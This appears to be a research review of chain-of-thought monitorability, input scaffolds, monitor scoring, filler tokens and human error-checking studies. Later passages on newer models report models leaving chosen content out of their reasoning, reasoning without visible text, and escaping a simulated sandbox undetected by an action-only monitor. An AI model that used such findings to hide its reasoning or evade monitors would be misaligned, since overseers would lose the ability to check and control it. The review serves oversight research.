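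The finding that answers often stay the same when the reasoning is changed depends more on the task. A model that already knows when two bands formed may not need to write the dates down. On the puzzles that Liu and colleagues used, a small model got under 20% right without written reasoning and over 90% with it. Qwen2.5-7B similarly relied on written partial counts to reach the total when it counted a long list. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that a chain of thought can work as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, and that most safety analyses may not require it to report every cause of an answer. A template is therefore more likely to give an overseer useful steps on a task that the model can't do without written reasoning.

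Whether decomposition makes reasoning more faithful depends on how it is done and how faithfulness is measured. Answering subquestions in separate calls made a 2023 model's answers depend more on its steps and reduced the effect of a user's suggestion. Writing the subquestions in one text also made answers depend more on the steps, but it increased the effect of suggestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still ranked this second method above an ordinary chain of thought, by converting the test results to a common scale and averaging them. That ranking does not hold up, because a large gain on inserted errors can hide a loss on suggestions, and an overseer worried about a model that agrees with its users would care mainly about the loss.

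## When does a gain in accuracy pass through text that a monitor can read?

The argument from necessity is a general form of the idea that written steps matter most when a model can't do the task without them. If a task is too hard for a model to do in its activations alone, the model has to do part of the work in writing, where a monitor can read it.

Emmons and colleagues used this argument in 2025 to explain why monitors had missed the influence of hints in earlier experiments, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). The models could answer the questions without reasoning, so their written steps may only have justified answers they had already reached.

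The argument suggests a way to sort input scaffolds, by whether they help a model write useful steps or do more in its activations.

### Why a hard task forces a model to write

In a language model, information moves only up the layers. A token's activations at layer 10 can influence later tokens at layer 11 and above, but not at layer 5. Once a result reaches the top layer, the model can return it to the bottom only by writing a token.

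Suppose a model has 28 layers and each step of a calculation takes four of them. The model can do at most seven consecutive steps before it has to write something down. If a calculation has 20 steps and each needs the result of the one before, the model needs at least three passes through its layers, with a written result after each of the first two. If the 20 steps don't depend on each other, the model may be able to do them side by side in a single pass.

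In this example, two short intermediate results would be enough, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to express them in words a reader would understand. Reasoning models usually write far more than this minimum because of their training.

### What else has to be true

Researchers can test whether a model needs to write out its reasoning by having it answer with and without reasoning. Bürger and colleagues count the reasoning as necessary for an answer only if the model would give that answer less than 1% of the time without it. This standard is stricter than a gain in average accuracy, because a model whose accuracy rises from 20% to 90% with reasoning could still answer some of the questions without it.

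The text must also be necessary for the property being monitored. For example, Qwen2.5-7B has to write down the count for each part of a long divided list to get the total right, but it doesn't have to write whether it counted words or commas. Bürger and colleagues rank tasks by how much of the monitored property has to pass through the reasoning. They hypothesise that monitoring becomes reliable when the model must spend enough consecutive steps on that property. Their experiments show that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer.

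The argument also depends on the assumptions that models write in ordinary language and don't choose what to leave out. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) supports the second assumption, finding that frontier reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning. The monitor also has to understand what it reads, and the jury of models judging DeepSeek-14B's security analyses often did not.

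### How OpenAI scores a monitor

The evaluations that OpenAI published in December 2025 measure monitorability directly, without first checking whether the reasoning was necessary. The 13 evaluations cover 24 environments and use three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result that researchers can measure, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

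The main score is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses and defines as:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a hint changed the answer in 20 of 100 responses. A monitor flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. Its score is the product of its true positive rate, 0.75, and its true negative rate, 0.90, which is 0.675. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 responses correctly but score zero, as would one that flagged everything. Flagging half the responses at random would score about 0.25.

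In practice, it is hard to know which answers the hint changed, because a model's answers vary between runs. Bürger and colleagues calculate a minimum, and note that OpenAI's researchers use the same quantity:

minimum share influenced by the hint = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

If the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer is 60% with the hint and 15% without, the hint must have influenced at least 75% of the hinted answers. If the model acknowledges that influence in its reasoning for only 30% of all hinted answers, a monitor reading the reasoning would catch at most 30/75, or 40%, of the influenced answers.

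This calculation applies to a group of responses and can't show whether the hint influenced any particular one. It also can't identify a monitor's false alarms, because a hint may affect a model's reasoning without changing its answer. For this reason, the true negative rate is the less certain half of g-mean² on intervention tests, and Bürger and colleagues leave it out.

### Longer thinking and smaller models

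OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they thought for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. But the results varied with the behaviour, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect that a model is trying to please the user.

Model size matters too, because a larger model does more computation for each token and so has more opportunity to work something out before writing anything. To test this, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability.

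A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needed more computation to answer, and in some comparisons it was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". The comparison did not include the extra time a user might wait.

The evidence for this trade-off is limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend, perhaps by chance. OpenAI also measured capability on tasks close to those in training, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar tasks.

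Longer reasoning seems to help monitors because it contains more information, not simply because it is longer. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, monitors gained more from the model's reasoning about a question than from its answer. The questions helped most when the model had done little reasoning at first. Monitors also improved faster with more thinking time when they could read the chain of thought than when they could see only the model's actions.

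### Shortening or lengthening the reasoning

If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, methods that shorten it may save computation but make oversight harder. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, tested eight methods that change how Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, reasons. Four shortened its reasoning, for example by skipping the thinking stage or setting a token budget. The other four encouraged more reasoning, for example by having the model refine its own answer.

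The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and ethics, and added cues, such as a user's suggestion or a tick mark, that pointed to a wrong option. They then compared the average output length under each method with how the model handled the cues.

| Measure | Correlation with output length |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 |
| Mentions the cue but keeps its original answer | 0.73 |
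| Mentions the cue | 0.63 |
| Switches to the cued answer | −0.53 |
| Switches without mentioning the cue | −0.63 |

All five correlations favour longer reasoning, but eight methods provide little evidence. If each method counts as one data point, only the first two correlations exceed the threshold of about 0.71 for significance at the 5% level. The methods also differed in ways other than length, so length may not be the cause.

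The last measure has another problem, because the researchers calculated it from two overall rates:

switches without a mention = (1 − share that mention the cue) × share that switch

Suppose 20 of 100 responses switch to the cued answer and 20 mention the cue. The formula gives 16%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the same 20 responses did both, to 20%, if none did both.

Yang and colleagues also found that the monitor missed fewer switched answers when the output was longer. This could be because the model switched less often, even if the monitor was no better at detecting switches. The monitor also raised many false alarms. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers estimated that it missed a switch in about 3% of responses and flagged an unchanged answer in about 49%. An overseer would have to investigate all those flags to benefit from the low rate of misses.

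These results agree with OpenAI's finding about longer thinking but are weaker evidence for it. They suggest that someone who adds "answer briefly" to a prompt should check what the monitor loses, even if accuracy doesn't drop.

### Gains from tokens that mean nothing

Some input scaffolds raise accuracy without any written reasoning. The simplest is filler, meaningless tokens such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50, placed between the question and the answer.

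Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a model that answers immediately can work on the complete question only at the end of the prompt. Filler tokens after the question can help because each one also goes through every layer, where attention heads and MLPs can do more computation. The activations at one filler token might retrieve one fact while those at another retrieve a second, and the model can combine the two when it answers.

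Fixed filler, such as a row of dots, lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't let it take more consecutive steps. Researchers choose the dots in advance, so the dots can't carry an intermediate result back to the bottom layer as a written number can. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow would still have to go through text that the model writes.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) measured the effect in several large open-weight models:

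| Model and task | Filler | Accuracy without filler (%) | Accuracy with filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, adding two facts | 50 dots | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2, adding two facts | Counting to 50 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, systems of equations | 25 dots | 28.7 | 39.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, systems of equations | Counting to 25 | 28.7 | 45.8 |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so the researchers suppressed its reasoning and told it not to reason in words. After seeing a few examples, it wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts, and the table includes only those attempts in its results. They also cite earlier work by Greenblatt, who found that filler helped commercial models on harder tasks and that the gain increased smoothly with the amount of filler.

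Filler before the question did not help on these tasks. This supports the explanation above, because a model can't process a question at tokens that come before it. It also makes it unlikely that the models improved simply because the prompt was longer.

Repeating the question should have a similar effect, with one more advantage. The model processes each word of the first copy before it has seen the rest of the question, but it can draw on the whole first copy when it processes the second. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept a running count of a list mainly when the question came before the list. If a prompt gave the list and the question twice, in either order, the second copy of the list would follow a question, so the model could use the question while processing the list. An overseer would see the same final number as before, with no record of how the extra copy helped.

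The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the type of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 types on multiplication problems, with ten worked examples in the prompt. Most types sharply lowered accuracy, and the names of animals, fruits or colours lowered it from 90.6% to nearly zero. Some of this loss may not reflect worse multiplication, because the animal names also led the model to abandon the short answer format in the examples.

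In the same study, filler made no difference when the model couldn't already do the task. Without worked examples, the model scored zero on the multiplication problems with every type of filler and with none. Without filler, another company's deployment of the model scored 99.3% on the problems, almost nine points higher than the first deployment. That gap is larger than the 3-point gain for DeepSeek V3, so a small filler effect means little unless the researchers use the same deployment throughout.

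Filler can also serve as a control for written reasoning, because it adds tokens without adding content. If a model is as accurate with 200 dots as with 200 tokens of reasoning, the words weren't necessary for that accuracy, even if each written step is correct.

### How much newer models can do without writing

The necessity argument depends on what a model can do without writing, and that changes as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening, based on its pre-release tests of frontier models. The institute had predicted a decline in May, in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026). Some of the properties are weakening faster than it expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,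 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the December report.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

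These times estimate difficulty, not how many consecutive steps a model can do. A student may spend much of the 40 minutes recalling a theorem or trying several approaches, which a model might do in parallel. A limit on consecutive steps could still exist, but many problems that used to require written reasoning no longer do. Constantin (2026) had already reported in September that safety researchers thought Astra reasoned less in visible text (*Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

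The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The results weaken the assumption, which OpenAI had supported in March, that models can't choose what to leave out. They come from models given explicit instructions, and the report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

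A third test shows what can happen when a monitor doesn't read the reasoning. Models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs:

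(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 0.16

The institute tested a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The monitor had no access to the model's reasoning, so the test can't show whether reading it would have helped.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their base model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

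This partly conflicts with OpenAI's results from December 2025, in which two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability. The earlier study measured how well monitors performed, while the later one measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. Pachocki and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies. A model might be able to control its reasoning but not do so.

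The same scaffold may therefore improve accuracy through readable text in one model but not in the next. A model that once needed to list numbered shapes to count them might later use the numbers without writing them out, or not need them at all.

### Separate evidence for each link

A monitor may not benefit even if a scaffold leads a model to write and use better steps. In November 2026, Li and colleagues argued that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. Their experiments with security flaws and the Stanford professor's endorsement illustrate both points.

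In the security experiment, three models produced 34 incorrect analyses, and the jury marked only 4 of them as incorrect. With a stricter rubric that required quotes from the code, the jury made the opposite mistake and marked almost no analyses as correct.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a human expert who received the same material scored 0.56 for agreement with the original human labels, while the jury scored about 0.15. A person could already judge the reasoning fairly well, though someone who blamed the jury's failure on unfaithful reasoning might try to make the reasoning longer or more explicit.

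Li and colleagues propose that researchers list every link a claim depends on and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their example is a university that audits a tutoring model for deference to authority. The professor experiment would justify using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. The reasoning mentioned the professor in 73% of the selected cases, but that doesn't show how the endorsement affected the model.

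Under this standard, two links would qualify as supported for Qwen2.5-7B and a list divided by bars, the link from the list to the written counts and the link from those counts to the total. The link from the counts to a monitor's verdict would still be an assumption. Researchers could test it by planting wrong counts and measuring how many a monitor finds.

Better monitors would not necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues think newer models will probably make better monitors, but point out that a monitor can succeed from the final answer alone, in which case its success is not evidence about the reasoning. Once monitors may be better than people, agreement with human labels will also stop being a good test. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as running a reported exploit to see if it works.

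### Which scaffolds put the work into text

Researchers can test whether a scaffold's gain depends on writing by measuring the gain twice, once when the model answers immediately and once when it writes steps first:

extra gain with writing = gain with written steps − gain with immediate answers

Suppose a scaffold raises accuracy from 40% to 45% when the model answers immediately, and from 50% to 80% when it writes out its steps first. The gain is 25 points larger with written steps, so most of the benefit depends on writing. This comparison is valid only if the instructions for written steps are the same with and without the scaffold, and the model does not reason in a hidden chain of thought before its "immediate" answer. Testing the model with filler in place of the steps would show whether the words matter or only the additional tokens.

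Few studies include all these conditions, so the classification below is partly a judgement.

| Scaffold | Does the gain pass through readable text? |
|---|---|
| Separators with a request for part counts | Mostly yes, in models that can't combine the parts silently |
| Subquestions answered in separate calls | Partly, since the final call uses the written answers |
| Numbers on shapes | Often, if the model lists the numbers, but the total may not depend on the list |
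| Grid lines and shading | Only if the model writes positions or measurements that it would otherwise leave out |
| Option letters | No, beyond the choice itself |
| Filler and repeated questions | No |

The scaffolds near the top of the table prompt the model for an intermediate result or give it a name for something it has to track. Those near the bottom make the input easier to process or give the model more tokens to compute with. A designer can sometimes move a scaffold up the table by changing the request, for example asking for the number of every triangle before the total.

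## Do people catch more errors when the reasoning is structured?

Readable steps help a human overseer only if the overseer notices the mistakes in them. Researchers test this by showing people model answers in different formats, some of them wrong, and asking whether each one is correct. Structure could help by giving readers specific places to look for errors, but it could also make a wrong answer look as though someone had already checked it.

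### Highlighting the facts a model uses

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, which uses colour to link a model's answer to the question. Following eight worked examples in the prompt, the model first copies out the question and puts numbered tags around the facts needed to answer it. It then writes its reasoning, with the matching tag around each mention of a fact. A program turns the tags into colours, so "85 miles" in the question might have the same blue background as the 85 in the calculation. The model writes the tags itself, so they are not strictly an input scaffold, but the tagged question becomes part of its input before it starts the answer.

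Across 22 tasks and up to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the method usually beat an ordinary chain of thought. The average gain was 2.6 points in arithmetic, 2.6 in reading and general questions, 2.5 in logic and 2.0 on harder tasks, many with long inputs. The gain was largest on familiar problems with an unusual condition added, such as a breeding puzzle about "permanently infertile lions". The paper reports that gain as 11.4 points, but one model's average doesn't match its three scores, and recalculating from the individual scores gives 9.0.

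The tags account for only part of the improvement. Copying out the question without tags also raised accuracy. Moving the answer tags in the worked examples to random phrases lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, but it was still 1.2 points above an ordinary chain of thought.

### The same answers with and without colour

For the human study, Nguyen and colleagues chose 120 highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong, and made a copy of each without highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see answers either with or without highlights. Each student judged ten answers and had two minutes for each.

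| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Highlights made people faster and a little better at confirming correct answers, but also raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 28% to 45%. Both versions had the same wording, so the text can't explain this.

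The evidence that highlights hurt accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they help on correct ones. If the groups were about equal in size and the reported standard deviations describe differences between students, the drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain on correct ones is 0.9. The scoring may have exaggerated both effects. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the student's judgment as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights took longer, so they probably ran out of time more often.

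The coloured highlights show where a number came from, but not whether the model found every relevant fact or calculated correctly. Students missed errors of both kinds. In a question about how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter, the model highlighted two and answered "2", but the passage mentioned a third. In another answer, the model calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097.

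### How an average hides the harm

The overall share of right verdicts depends on how often the model is right:

right verdicts = model accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − model accuracy) × share of wrong answers rejected

In the study, half the answers were wrong, and highlights lowered the overall share from 75.5% to 69.7%. Most models in use are right more often than that. Here is what the same rates would produce for 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time:

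| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 749 | 803 |
| Correct answers rejected | 201 | 147 |
| Wrong answers caught | 36 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 23 |
| All right verdicts | 785 | 830 |

The overall share of correct verdicts now rises by 4.5 points, but people accept over 60% more wrong answers. Highlights improve the average when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues warn that averages can mislead here and report the two rates separately. They also use this formula to estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.3 points across 17 datasets, but that average also hides the increase in accepted wrong answers.

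OpenAI scores automated monitors by multiplying the two rates, which gives a score that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. By that measure, the students scored 0.57 without highlights and 0.46 with them.

### Speed, confidence and accuracy

Faster checking could still be worthwhile if an overseer used the time to check more answers. In an hour, a reader at these speeds would check about 76 answers with highlights and 58 without. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the reader would catch about two wrong answers either way, because the extra speed would make up for the lower rate of catching errors. But the reader would also approve more wrong answers, an average of 1.7 with highlights and 0.8 without.

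A reader's confidence is also a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the US law school admission test with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer. Afterwards, everyone estimated their own score.

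| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Estimated score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups give the fairest comparison because both used GPT-5. Summaries raised people's trust without improving their scores. The full-trace group did worse, but it also used a different model and had to press a button to see the answer, so the length of the trace may not be the cause. Both models got five of the ten problems right, so the gap wasn't simply due to one model giving more correct answers. All three groups expected to score about 8, so the full-trace group's larger overestimate came from its lower scores.

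Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, with no reliable difference between the groups. These ratings would therefore do little to help a supervisor decide which verdicts to recheck.

Traces look less harmful in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The researchers gave high-school graduates answers to Indian engineering entrance questions, which most participants could not solve themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four correct and four wrong answers. Seeing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning trace raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong answers at 54%. According to the abstract, traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer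 is correct, but these figures don't support that.

A one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers slightly, to 58%, while arguments for and against the answer lowered it to 47%. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Readers also misjudged which explanation showed how the model had worked. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided justification helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace, even though a different model had written the justifications after seeing R1's answers.

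An overseer needs readers who reject a high share of wrong answers without rejecting too many correct ones. Speed matters once readers meet that standard. A reader's confidence is useful only if it is clearly higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

### Steps as places to look

The best evidence that structure helps comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 125 people each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, shown in one of four formats, and had to identify the faulty step in any solution they thought wrong. They detected errors 73.5% of the time with plain text, 80.6% when they could move through coloured steps one at a time, 82.5% when the steps looked like lines of code, and 85.6% when a diagram linked each quantity to the ones it came from. People were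 also fastest with the diagram, taking 58 seconds per solution compared with 65 for plain text.

Zhou and colleagues drew on a pool of 450 flawed solutions and 50 correct ones. If participants saw a similar mix, someone who called every solution wrong would have caught every error. So we can't tell from the detection rates whether the new formats helped people tell good solutions from bad ones or just made them more suspicious. This may also explain why colour seemed to help here but hurt in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where half the answers were correct and participants didn't have to find a faulty step.

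Explanations can help people accept an AI's correct answers and overcome its wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law school admission questions were 72.5% accurate when they saw a model-written explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. With the explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but overcame only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

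Links between steps may matter more in long solutions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a participant who used a visual tool to trace a wrong final answer back through a 97-step solution. But the tool had already marked the suspected errors, and the 16 participants gave feedback on the tool rather than comparing it with plain text.

### When more structure is worse

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted a single error in some of GPT-5's correct solutions and showed them to 50 people in six formats. The table gives four of the formats.

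| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. Each person judged only one solution per format in this task, so the false-alarm rates rest on very few cases. Rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit two and five false alarms out of 26. The formats differed much more in how often people found the faulty step, though some of that difference may depend on where the researchers planted the errors.

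These results don't necessarily conflict with Zhou and colleagues'. Lim and colleagues' ordinary format already divided the reasoning into steps that readers could check individually. The plan and the template added text that readers had to compare with the solution. Dividing the same reasoning into steps may therefore help readers catch errors even if adding more text about the reasoning doesn't.

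The reasoning that helps a model most may also be hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), models became most accurate after training on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, which people rated the least understandable and most tiring. But such ratings may be a poor guide to how well people catch errors. In Lim and colleagues' study, the format people liked best was not the one in which they found the most errors.

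### Signs of care and missing steps

Readers may also trust an answer because it comes with evidence, without looking at that evidence. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that adding citations to a model's answers raised trust even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported lower trust, possibly because checking exposed the problem or because doubtful readers were more likely to check.

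Lower trust may not be enough either. *PaperTrail* (2026) linked each claim in an answer to evidence in research papers. This made readers more cautious but did not by itself change their behavior.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which errors people notice. Each of 800 participants read one piece of step-by-step reasoning about a moral situation shown in a picture, then said whether the reasoning contained an error.

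| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Important step left out | 39.4% |
| Steps that contradict each other | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Participants reported a missing step only 24 percentage points more often than they reported an error in sound reasoning. Some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Participants also reported errors in 50% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "possibly" and in 41% when it used words such as "definitely", although their trust in the system hardly differed.

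Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six vision-language models, with no errors planted in it, and found that missing steps were the most common fault. This is a problem for the idea that each step gives a reader a place to look, because a step the model left out does not appear on the page. The overlooked field goal was an error of this kind. Highlights marked the two kicks the model had counted, but the third looked like the rest of the passage.

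A format could expose some omissions by including a space for each item the model must report. If an image has four numbered rows and the model gives counts for only three, a reader can see the gap without looking at the image. But this works only when someone knows in advance what the answer should contain, and the model can still fill the fourth space with a wrong number.

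## How brittle are the gains?

A gain from a scaffold is brittle if it disappears after a change that shouldn't matter. Researchers can test for this by changing the scaffold's appearance, such as the colour of the numbers on an image, giving the same scaffold to another model, or trying it on a similar task. An overseer needs the gain to survive such changes because nobody can test a scaffold in every form people will use.

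A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the scaffold's content caused it. If a block of useful concepts raises a model's score from 50% to 54%, an empty block of the same shape might have raised it too.

### Matched controls

*Beyond Direct Gains* (He, Dai and colleagues, ICML 2026) tried to separate the effect of the content from that of the block by comparing five conditions on 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems. The examples here, for the problem of integrating x·eˣ, are invented.

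| Condition | What comes with the problem |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | Nothing |
| Format only | A block headed "Concept" with no useful content |
| Helpful | "Use integration by parts" |
| Misleading | "Use partial fractions", a real method that doesn't apply here |
| Wrong fact | "The derivative of eˣ is x·eˣ⁻¹" |

The format-only condition splits the simple gain in two:

helpful − no scaffold = (helpful − format only) + (format only − no scaffold)

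If an empty block alone raised the score from 50% to 53%, the concepts would account for only 1 of the 4 points gained.

The misleading and wrong-fact conditions test whether a model evaluates the block's content. A model that ignored the content would score about the same whatever the block contained. One that followed it uncritically would score higher with good concepts and lower with misleading or wrong ones.

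Each problem also came in three randomised versions, which let He and colleagues measure stable accuracy. This counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right. In this invented example, the model attempts four problems:

| Problem | Versions solved, format only | Versions solved, helpful concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Average accuracy rises from 6 of 12 versions to 8 of 12, a gain of 17 points. Stable accuracy stays at one problem in four. If the concept had instead fixed only the last version of problem 2, average accuracy would have risen by 8 points, but stable accuracy would have doubled.

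He et al. tested nine settings. Helpful concepts gave higher stable accuracy than the format-only block in most of them, but the average gain was only 1.22 points, or about 24 problems in 2,000. If two conditions disagreed on 200 problems, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 points in one setting. The consistency of the gain across settings is therefore better evidence than its size in any one of them.

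He and colleagues do not attribute the 1.22 points solely to the concepts' meaning. A format-only control can itself change how a model behaves, as the blank margins on puzzle boards did. Concepts also give the model information about the method, which neutral marks and separators do not, so the figure doesn't apply to those scaffolds. The same controls can still be used to test them.

### Small changes to a text prompt

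The best-known evidence of brittleness comes from Sclar and colleagues, who in 2023 varied details such as spacing, separators and capital letters in prompts with worked examples. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. GPT-3.5's differed by up to 56 points, but its median spread over 53 tasks was only 6.4. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not remove the problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a later comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, in which no format was best in every case and more capable models were less sensitive to format, but still affected by it.

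Some later effects are also large. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points when a system forced it to write XML, so a 2026 model can be just as fragile.

But much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. On one set of school science questions, it first scored the open-weight models by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. With this method, it was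 between 0.4 and 2 points for each of the seven models.

Average accuracy can stay stable across templates while individual answers change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. GPT-4.1-mini was either always right or always wrong on 68% of the mathematics questions, and Gemma-2 on 52% of a set of hard science questions. On the rest, whether the model was right depended on the template. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That seems fair for average scores, but not for an overseer deciding whether to trust one answer.

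*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also finds that scoring explains much of the effect. It tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks in five prompt formats, collecting 140,000 answers. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer. Failure to extract an answer is a problem for software that needs it, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned worse.

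Average accuracy on ordinary questions often moves by only a point or two when the wording changes, provided the scoring recognises every correct answer. Strict output formats can still reduce accuracy by much more. There is less evidence for 2026 models.

### The style of a mark

Visual marks can be fragile even when the answer is easy to score. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (Feng, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models with 16 marker styles that varied in colour, shape, size and label position. In one task, the model had to say which of two marked points in a photograph was closer to the camera. In another, it had to match a marked point on one object to the corresponding point on a second object.

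Changing the marker style shifted accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions. Llama 4 Scout judged depth better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers but worse with blue ones. On the matching task, smaller label text lowered accuracy by more than 10% for Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B. No style was best for every model. In the depth task, size and label position usually mattered more than colour or shape.

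Most styles made a statistically significant difference for at least one model. That alone is weak evidence, because nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result by chance 37% of the time. The largest shifts are harder to dismiss, since Feng and colleagues used test sets much larger than the usual 100 or so questions. When they drew random samples of 100 questions from these sets, the choice of sample alone could change how the models ranked.

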